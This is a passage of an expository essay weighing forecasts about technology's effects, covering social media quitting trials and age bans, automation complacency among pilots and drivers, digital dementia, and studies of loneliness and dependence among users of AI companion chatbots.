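| Quitting Instagram for six weeks, 2020 | 15,585 adults | 0.04 |
| Ten smaller trials of using less, combined | 1,491 people | 0.25 (depression only) |

The estimate in the last row comes from *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) and is already corrected for publication bias. Its margin of error runs from 0.10 to 0.41, so even the low end is above the large experiments' estimates.

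One likely reason is that participants in these trials know whether they have cut back, and most have heard that cutting back is good for them. In the 2020 experiment, the comparison group also quit for a week, so everyone believed they were in a study of quitting. The small trials may also have recruited people with more to gain, such as the distressed participants in Davis and Goldfield's study.

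Other studies found less benefit from giving up or limiting social media. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), a preregistered meta-analysis, found that giving it up had no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. In *Experimentally manipulating social media abstinence*, Hall, Xing and colleagues (2019) assigned 130 people to give it up for zero to four weeks and found no overall effect on loneliness or well-being. In trials described in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, most young adults asked to stay under 30 minutes a day did not, and those who cut back gained no more than people who carried on as usual. Since most people did not keep to the limit, advice to use social media less may do little even if using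 it less would help.

### What users expected of quitting

The 2018 experiment also tested users' own predictions. Before it began, the median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Participants named a price for a second four weeks both before and after quitting, and the experience lowered that price by up to 14 percent relative to the comparison group's. They seem to have slightly overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. One had expected to miss news of other people's daily lives but said afterwards, "I really didn't miss it at all."

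But the correction was modest. About 80 percent of those who quit said quitting had been good for them, but most still wanted a substantial sum to quit again. Those who quit were also more likely than the comparison group to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less. Another participant, an introvert who spent a lot of time alone, felt "very cut off" from friends, which recalls the introverts in Kraut's follow-up.

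### Whether one person can quit for a whole group

Haidt and his allies think that experiments like these miss most of the harm. A teenager who quits alone benefits from quitting but is left out of the plans and jokes that classmates still make online. If the whole class quit, nobody would be left out. The economists who ran both deactivation experiments accept that the effects could differ if many people quit together.

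The experiments also mostly leave out children. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined randomized trials from 32 articles, all of which studied college students or adults, with an average age of about 23. If social media does its damage at age 12, trials of people in their twenties will not detect it.

Haidt's side also argues that people feel worse in the first days after quitting anything habit-forming, so brief trials may measure withdrawal. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* criticizes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson for counting such results as evidence against Haidt and Twenge, who had predicted them. This is a fair objection to trials that last a few days. But participants in the 2018 experiment answered texts about how they felt throughout its four weeks, and if anything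 the gains were largest in the first week. None of the weekly estimates was statistically significant, so the pattern is only weak evidence against withdrawal.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and one of Haidt's best-known critics, argues that researchers have spent years looking for large effects and have found small and mixed ones. Studies that follow young people over time, she says, tend to show that those who already have problems use social media more or differently, rather than that social media causes the problems. A country that blames phones may then neglect the other causes of teenage depression. Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems* summarizes a meta-analysis of 46 studies that supports Odgers, as it found no clinically relevant link between the two.

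The college study can help test for peer effects because Facebook reached whole campuses at once. If peer effects multiplied the harm, Facebook's arrival should have hurt students much more than quitting helps one person. Braghieri and colleagues estimated the harm at 0.085 standard deviations, nearly the same as the 0.09 benefit from quitting in the 2018 experiment, which gives little sign of a large multiplier. But Facebook in 2005 was a much simpler site that students used on computers, and college students are not 12-year-olds, so Haidt can reasonably say that nobody has yet run the right test.

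*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) gives him some support among younger people. The study surveyed 1,195 Melbourne students every year. Teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day were more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than an hour, by about six in every 100. Among girls aged 12 and 13, the difference was about 11 in 100, with a margin of error from 3 to 19. Measuring use a year before the symptoms makes reverse causation less likely, but a girl who is becoming unhappy at 12 may both scroll more and be depressed at 13.

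### Age limits and phone bans

Australia has begun the closest thing to a test on whole peer groups. Since December 10, 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Haidt predicted that children would get "countless hours of their childhoods back to sleep, study, or socialize" (quoted in Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026, *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*). Amanda Third, a researcher quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Most people think social media is bad for kids*, doubted that the law would have a massive effect on mental health, at least in the short term.

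The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed families before the law took effect and questioned about 800 of the children again three months later. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress, well-being and time spent with friends had not changed. They were messaging and playing online games more often, as one would expect if they were moving to other apps.

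These results are weak evidence against Haidt's forecast because so few children lost their accounts. Suppose losing an account improves a child's mood by 0.1 standard deviations. If one child in ten loses an account, the average improvement is 0.01 standard deviations, far too small for a survey of 800 children to detect. Even if platforms enforce the law perfectly, it may not reduce children's social media use much, because they can still watch YouTube without an account.

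The most interesting change was in children's beliefs about each other. The share who thought most kids their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 percent, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43 to 36 percent. If Haidt is right about peer pressure, these beliefs should change before moods do. But eSafety suggests that publicity about the law may have changed the beliefs, and there was no comparison group in a country without a ban.

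Before the law started, 44 percent of the children expected it to affect them badly and 19 percent expected it to do them good. Three months later, 20 percent reported bad effects, 12 percent reported good ones, and 65 percent reported none. This looks like the impact bias, but it is not a clean example because the ban never reached many of the children.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 teenagers and compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should differ in little except whether the law covers them. After three months, more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, but the planned analysis found no clear jump in use at the 16th birthday.

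Barnes's team chose a sample large enough to detect a 45-point difference in daily use at the cutoff, so the study could easily miss a smaller effect. The design is also a poor test of Haidt's main claim, because a 15-year-old and a 16-year-old in the same class share friends. If the law changed the whole class, both would change and the comparison would show no effect. The team plans another survey in December 2026. The government has likened the law to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

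School phone bans are easier to enforce, and the evidence on them is mixed. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) studied 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools, some with strict phone rules and some with permissive ones. Pupils at strict schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but not detectably less over the whole week, and their mental well-being was no better. Schools choose their own rules, so strict schools may have differed from permissive ones in other ways.

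Sara Abrahamsson (2024), in *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health*, used the different dates on which Norwegian middle schools banned phones to study the bans' effects, much as Braghieri's team had used the dates of Facebook's arrival. After a ban, girls saw specialists less often for psychological problems, and bullying fell among both girls and boys. This design deals better with differences between schools, but it is reliable only if schools did not introduce other measures against bullying at the same time.

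### How the predictions did

People who predicted that social media would make users less happy were right about the direction of the average effect, at least for American adults who quit for a few weeks. Optimistic predictions were more accurate for some groups, such as the extraverts Kraut studied, than for the population as a whole. Happiness surveys also may not be enough to settle the matter, since people who felt better without Facebook still wanted to be paid to stay off it.

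Forecasts of a generation in crisis implied effects much larger than those measured. Allcott and colleagues note that an index of young Americans' emotional state worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The largest improvement in their 2020 experiment, among young women who quit Instagram for six weeks, was less than a third of that size, though six weeks may not be enough to undo the effects of years of use.

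Some evidence from Instagram and from the youngest girls in Melbourne supports the prediction that girls suffer most. Yet quitting Facebook helped people over 35 most, a group that hardly figures in the public debate. Averages also can't rule out severe harm to particular children. In 2026, American juries found Meta liable for harming young users, with penalties of almost $1 billion, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia's social media ban for teens may not be the best solution* (2026). The same article describes the evidence of harm to most adolescents as inconclusive, which is compatible with the verdicts.

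The evidence is stronger for some predicted causes of harm than for others. Lost sleep is plausible for people who use their phones at night, but the estimated loss of time with friends shrank once researchers measured phone use directly instead of asking people about it. Social comparison has better support, though mostly from studies that inferred it from which users were harmed. Whether the harm comes from lost time or comparison matters for policy, because a child who switches from Instagram to a game spends as long on a screen but no longer scrolls through classmates' photographs.

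## Attention, memory and skill when machines take over a task

Automation is supposed to free people from work that a machine can do. The engineers who automated factories, power stations and cockpits also hoped to remove human error, because many of them saw the operator as unreliable and inefficient. The operator would only have to supervise the machine and step in if it failed, which sounds like an easier job.

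In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation left human operators with a harder job. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators control a continuous industrial process. Her forecast has held up better than most about drones, games or phones.

### From watching to taking over

Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's share usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

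When a machine takes over a task, the operator stops practicing it, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of watching the machine, a once-experienced operator may be a beginner again. Knowledge also fades, and Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that readers passed an exam in and have not thought about since.

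Experiments from around 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. Bainbridge points out that making operators log the readings doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

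When the machine eventually fails, the operator has to take over. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that, and must also take unusual actions because something is already wrong. This requires more skill than normal operation, but the operator is now less skilled than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

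In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge did not argue that automation always makes things worse. She cited a study in which people did a single simple control task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot reported planning more deeply during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because it freed them to think.

### Failures that nobody notices

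When people check a usually reliable machine too little and so miss its failures, psychologists call it automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured it with 40 people in a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four half-hour sessions, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in other systems. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed.

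For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed. The results suggest that people stop checking a machine once its behavior becomes predictable, even if it isn't especially reliable.

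Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the system was their only task. This complicates Bainbridge's account, which relied on experiments in which people grew worse at monitoring even with nothing else to do. In a half-hour session, at least, the problem seems to be that people with other work focus on it and leave the rest to the machine.

### What airline pilots forget

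Airline pilots are a good test of the claim about skill because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their thinking skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

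In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether working pilots stay sharp by continuing to fly and checking the computer's work, as airlines expect them to. The 16 Boeing 747 pilots in the study averaged nearly 18,000 hours in the air, and all had learned to fly without automation. Only two said they still practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows pilots which control movements to make) switched off. None practiced navigating by radio beacons, which pilots relied on before computers could follow a whole route.

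The team had the pilots fly a simulator without these aids and counted the serious errors.

| Task without the automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning a landing | 6 of 16 |
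| Identifying the point at which to abandon it | 7 of 16 |

The first two rows cover hand-flying, and the rest cover navigation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, though a little rusty. Their speed control slipped during the climb after an abandoned landing, one of the busiest phases. In navigation, they still knew how to operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 completed the navigation test without an error.

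Casner's team also disabled the cockpit's warning system without telling the pilots and made three instruments or systems fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter gave false readings, five pilots never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false figure until the control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. Half the pilots set off this warning at least four times.

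Pilots who sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Bainbridge had warned that a simulator cannot train people for faults nobody has thought of.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, except during the staged failures. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 percent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. That would be a very strong relationship, but with 16 pilots the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation may also exist because weaker pilots both daydream more and make more mistakes.

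The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how many of these errors came from years of relying on the computer. The 1971 experiment is better evidence of forgetting because it tested the same pilots before and after the break. It also found, as Casner did, that thinking skills faded faster than manual ones.

### Drivers who supervise their cars

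A partly automated car steers and controls its speed on a highway, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Bainbridge thought even trained operators could not do this kind of monitoring. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization, has tested how well ordinary drivers do it.

Drivers who used a Volvo with partial automation paid about as much attention as usual at first. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, after a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

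IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two more month-long studies. In one, 29 volunteers in a newer set of Volvo trials ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than off. Two of the three groups became more distracted as the month went on, and the third was distracted for over 30 percent of its time with the system on throughout the month. However, drivers chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat, which would inflate the difference from manual driving.

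The other study followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla for a month. If the car did not sense their hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder and then gave increasingly urgent alarms. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated alarms fell by 64 percent because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, not because they were paying more attention. The rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent, and drivers looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around each one. A few people were responsible for the worst behavior, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked someone out of the system.

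A larger body of research supports this, with some exceptions. In a study on real roads, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), drivers tended to shift their attention away from driving when partial automation was on. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that drivers with their hands off the wheel look less at the center of the road and at places where danger might appear. But an IIHS study reported by the car site InsideEVs suggested that such systems can make drivers more aware of their surroundings.

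A driver who doesn't have to steer can use the spare attention to look around or to read messages. Even drivers who look around may not be ready to take over the steering, though. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked farther ahead than manual drivers, but drove less steadily after taking over to avoid an obstacle.

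How often the system fails probably also matters. AAA (2025), the American motoring association, drove several cars with partial automation in heavy traffic and recorded a problem every 9.1 minutes on average, and the driver had to intervene in 85 percent of cases. Those cars are annoying to supervise, but the driver gets constant practice and has little reason to trust them. Bainbridge made the same point about plants with frequent alarms. A quiet highway at night is more dangerous in this respect because the car may go for hours without needing help.

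The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024 that happened in roughly those conditions. Two Fords on hands-free automation hit stationary cars on highways at night, killing three people. In both cases, a car ahead had just swerved to avoid the obstacle, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. One driver was looking at the infotainment screen. The other was impaired by substance use, probably using a phone, and driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

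The NTSB also blamed overreliance on the automation. Ford's system used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, but a brief glance ahead reset its timer. Two crashes cannot show how often overreliance leads to a crash, and drunk and distracted drivers also hit stopped cars without automation.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Crash statistics more directly test the hope that automation would remove human error. IIHS (2024) compared crash rates among Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Cars with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without these features. Cars that also had partial automation had 62 percent fewer, which seems to show an extra benefit.

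Jessica Cicchino, an IIHS researcher, found the same apparent benefit on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. The difference was also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights. Among BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to crashes in which a car left its lane. The cars were five to eleven years old, so newer systems may do better, but IIHS's president called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

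Emergency braking has a much better record than automation that runs all the time, and Bainbridge's argument may explain why. The driver still does all the ordinary driving, so the machine adds a second check without reducing the driver's practice or attention.

### Why Bainbridge's forecast did better

Bainbridge correctly predicted the direction of the effects on attention and thinking skills. She was only partly right about manual skill, since well-trained pilots kept most of theirs. She didn't predict how large the effects would be, which made her forecast harder to disprove. The measured effects range from a slight decline in manual control skill to a large rise in distracted driving.

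It is still unclear whether she was right about who would suffer most. She wrote that the first operators of automated plants were "riding on their skills" from the days of manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills. All of Casner's pilots had learned to fly by hand, and the team warned that its findings might not hold if airlines cut back on that training.

She succeeded partly because she started from studies of people at work. She knew how operators learned a process, why they arrived early, and that managers at one automated plant had to stay through the night shift to keep operators from switching back to manual control. Critics of drones more often started from an image of someone at a screen.

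Bainbridge's prediction was also modest. Long before 1983, psychologists had measured how people forget what they don't practice and stop looking at things that rarely change. Her prediction only required these effects to occur in a new setting. The claim that violent games create killers required a much larger inference, from what people do in a game to what they do in real life.

Hindsight may flatter her too, since people tend to remember the warnings that came true.

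### "Digital dementia"

A broader prediction, the "digital dementia" hypothesis, is that a lifetime of using digital technology worsens people's cognitive abilities. Baylor University's *Digital Dementia* notes that phrases such as "brain rot" have spread on social media, and supposes that most people would expect the hypothesis to be true.

*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, whose average age was about 69, to test whether technology use is linked to cognitive decline. Users of digital technology had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment of non-users. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, about 10 in every 100 users would be. In studies that followed people over time, users' rate of cognitive decline was about a quarter lower.

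Benge and Scullin call the opposite hypothesis "technological reserve", meaning that technology encourages habits that protect the mind. *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function* describes research suggesting that stimulation improves older people's thinking and long disuse damages it. Both hypotheses can start from this idea, because a device could provide stimulation or replace effort, depending on how its owner uses it.

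Selection is the obvious problem with these studies, which were all observational. People whose memory is starting to fail may give up computers because they find them confusing, so non-users would include more people already developing dementia. Wealthier and healthier people also use more technology. Benge and Scullin (2026) examined factors including socioeconomic status, health and social support, and the association remained after adjustment. But adjustment cannot fully account for cognitive decline that has not been diagnosed.

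The studies still count against the prediction of harm. If technology use were causing widespread dementia in this generation, selection would have to be strong enough to hide the harm and also produce a large apparent benefit. For these adults, the prediction seems wrong about the direction of the effect, or at least its size. It may still be right about younger people, because adults of 69 learned to write, calculate and find their way before they owned a computer, much as Casner's pilots learned to fly before they relied on one.

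### When losing a skill matters

People have made narrower forecasts about particular tools that resemble the warning about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*. They expected calculators to make pupils forget arithmetic, satellite navigation to weaken drivers' sense of direction, and search engines to leave people remembering less. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for leaving remembering, calculating or reasoning to something outside one's head.

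Each of these forecasts contains a claim about ability and a claim about harm. The first is that people will do worse without the tool, which is likely for thinking skills that they stop using. Bainbridge suggested one way this might happen. Research on memory had found that people remember information better when they have to think about its meaning, and she wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they didn't have to think. Turn-by-turn directions are such a display. Casner's pilots were used to a map that showed their position, and many lost their place without it.

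Doing worse without a tool harms people only if they will need the skill. A shopkeeper who has forgotten long division can replace the calculator's battery, and a driver whose phone dies can pull over and ask the way. Bainbridge applied the same test to automation, recommending that the machine shut a process down when stopping it is simple and cheap. A pilot cannot stop an aircraft in flight to look something up, so the pilot must already have the skill.

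People also need some skill to judge whether the tool is right. The shopkeeper doesn't need long division to see that a loaf of bread should not cost $400, but does need a rough sense of numbers. So it matters how a tool fails. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* distinguishes between a car that reaches a known limit and asks the driver to take over, and one that still appears to be working but does not respond properly. A dead calculator fails obviously, like the first car, but a wrong search result looks much like a right one, so the reader has to know enough to be suspicious.

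Adults who hand a familiar task to a machine risk becoming rusty, but children have not yet learned the skill. Bainbridge argued that the knowledge needed to deal with unusual situations develops only through use and feedback, and that people who learn it in a classroom without practice will not understand or remember much of it. If she was right, a child who hands the task to a machine from the start may never learn to tell when the machine is wrong.

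## Loneliness and dependence in users of AI companions

Some critics of AI companions expect people who turn to a chatbot for company to become worse at getting along with others, because that takes practice. Pilots can similarly lose the habit of working out where they are when they let a computer navigate. Optimists hope that chatbots will relieve loneliness for millions of people whom no human service could reach.

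*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports 28 million active users for Character.AI and 2.5 million for Replika. People also use general-purpose assistants for company. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analyzed a survey of 467 adults who talked to AI for social purposes, and about three-quarters named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT as their companion.

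### Two predictions that begin the same way

The hopeful prediction is that AI companions will make lonely people less lonely. They can open an app at any hour and get a sympathetic reply within seconds. Because the chatbot never shows boredom or criticizes them, they will feel understood and respected. Rehearsing awkward conversations with it may also make them bolder with other people.

The fearful prediction is that people will keep going back to the chatbot because this comfort is so easy to get. *Chatbots as social companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) traces one version to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argued in 2010 that time spent on artificial relationships comes out of human ones. Users would see their friends less and grow less confident with them. Friends, who are sometimes busy or in a bad mood, would start to seem like hard work. Eventually users would become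 emotionally dependent, feeling unable to cope without the chatbot or becoming distressed when it is unavailable, and would end up lonelier than before.

Both predictions depend on chatbots being comforting, since people are unlikely to neglect their friends for a program that makes them feel worse. Evidence that people feel better after a chat therefore can't show which prediction is right, but it does count against a third, that chatbots cannot comfort anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley, who doubts that chatbots can provide a meaningful sense of connection because "in the end, there's nothing there".

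### What users report and outsiders expect

In early 2023, Guingrich and Graziano questioned 82 regular Replika users, and asked 135 people who did not use such apps to imagine having a relationship with Replika. Both groups rated its effect on their lives from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), with 4 as neutral. Users' ratings averaged 5.2 for their social interactions, 4.8 for their relationships with family and friends, and 5.6 for self-esteem. Non-users' averages were 3.9, 3.8 and 4.2, so they expected very little effect. They were much more worried about dependence. When asked how good or bad it would be to depend on the chatbot a lot, users gave an average rating of 3.9 and non-users 2.3.

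The users may have been too positive. Guingrich and Graziano recruited them from a Reddit forum for Replika, where people who tried the app and disliked it have little reason to stay. The users also couldn't know how they would have felt without the chatbot. The non-users may also have been right about how a chatbot would affect them, because someone with plenty of friends has more to lose from spending hours on an app.

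One non-user wrote that chatbot relationships were for "people with few social skills who cannot make real friends", but survey data suggest that most young people who use AI companions have a strong friendship in person. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Thirty-three percent had used AI as a companion, and about 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if all of the 7 percent without such a friendship had used AI companions, about four in five companion users would still have one.

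Those who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness, but they may have turned to it because they were already lonely.

### Forecasts made before a 15-minute chat

For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned paid online participants in April 2023 to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group chatted with the same AI after hearing that it was a person. Before the activity, participants predicted how lonely and connected it would make them feel, and afterwards they rated the same feelings. The combined scale runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning less lonely.

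| Activity | People | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 58 | 61.2 | 63.7 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 37.7 | 25.6 |

People expected the AI companion to help a little, but it helped more. This is the opposite of the usual error in affective forecasting, which is to expect too strong a reaction. The underestimate seems to have little to do with AI, though, because people underestimated the chatbot's benefit by 9.1 points and YouTube's by 8.2.

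The groups are small partly because the team excluded 305 of its 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check. Most of them failed because of one confusing question, and the results held when the team put them back in. The bottom row of the table is less reliable because the team kept only the 37 percent of that group who believed they were talking to a person, and they may well have been the ones having the best conversations.

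Participants also rated how lonely they felt at that moment, before and after the 15 minutes. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points after a chat with the AI companion and by 7.1 after a chat with another participant, each about a quarter of a standard deviation. It fell by 3.1 points after YouTube, which chance could explain, and rose by 4.9 among people who did nothing. The chatbot therefore reduced loneliness about as much as a text chat with a stranger did, although a stranger provides little companionship. The AI was a version of GPT-3, and today's companions may be more comforting.

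A year later, the team ran a week-long experiment with a GPT-4 chatbot that could refer back to earlier conversations. The 314 people who completed the week chatted for 15 minutes a day, and their loneliness fell by an average of 5.91 points during each session. A separate group of 246 people had predicted a fall of 4.37 points. The 1.5-point gap was significant in a comparison that counted each person's seven daily answers as separate observations, which makes a result look more certain than it is. It was not significant in the analysis that allowed for repeated answers from the same person.

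De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people's forecasts may have improved because ChatGPT had made chatbots familiar. If so, people who have used a technology may forecast its short-term effects better than people who have only imagined using it.

The relief does not seem to have lasted from one day to the next. Chatbot users' loneliness before each chat averaged 36.6 over the week. A comparison group who only answered the questions scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth, so the chatbot users were no less lonely than the comparison group before they chatted. In a later review, De Freitas also describes the relief as acute rather than durable.

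### Why the chats helped

Another experiment tested the claim that AI companions reduce loneliness by making people feel heard. De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 and differing mainly in their instructions: a caring companion, a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, or a limited chatbot that could only do simple arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the limited chatbot. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, the companion scored 71, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12.

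People also rated the companion as better at conversation in general, but feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in loneliness. This is good evidence that a warm manner matters, but weaker evidence that feeling heard does, because people rated feeling heard at the end of the same session in which they reported being less lonely, and a better mood may lead people to rate the whole conversation more favorably.

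### Trials lasting two to four weeks

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

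Li had expected the chatbot to help about as much as the fellow student, so the researchers were too optimistic, whereas De Freitas's participants had been too pessimistic. De Freitas notes in his review that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also meet for coffee and make introductions to other people, which a chatbot couldn't do even with a better memory.

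The 21-day Replika trial found no overall effect on loneliness either. After one week and after two, participants who chatted with the chatbot for at least ten minutes a day wanted company more than those who played word games did, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, but the gap had disappeared by the end. The temporary difference could mean that the chatbot gave them an appetite for company or that it left them unsatisfied. The survey had no questions about whose company they wanted or whether they went looking for it.

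Some wellness apps have done better. De Freitas's review describes a six-week study in which college students using a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. That is a weak comparison, because people often feel better when given something that is supposed to help.

Few participants in these trials seem to have become dependent. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika at all, while 40 of the 65 people who had played word games had kept playing them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found that over five weeks, people who used chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached to them but not more dependent. However, people in both studies used chatbots because researchers had asked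 them to. Someone who downloads a companion app after a divorce may find it much harder to stop using it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

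But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes. This is the main evidence from trials for the fearful prediction. However, Fang and colleagues randomized the style of conversation but not how long people talked, so unhappy people may have chosen to talk more. The associations were also small. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether any of them would have been better off without one.

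### Surveys a year apart

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to report more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce their sense of connection.

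The two results could fit together if lonely people seek out chatbots and then feel somewhat lonelier. According to PsyPost, Folk and Dunn suspect that easy but shallow conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. Alternatively, the single question may have picked up passing moods or chance variation that the steadier measure did not. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

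Robert Kraut, who led the 1998 study of families new to the internet, also co-wrote the most direct test of crowding out. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship later, even after accounting for whether companionship was their original reason for using them. This supports one step in the fearful prediction, that the habit deepens.

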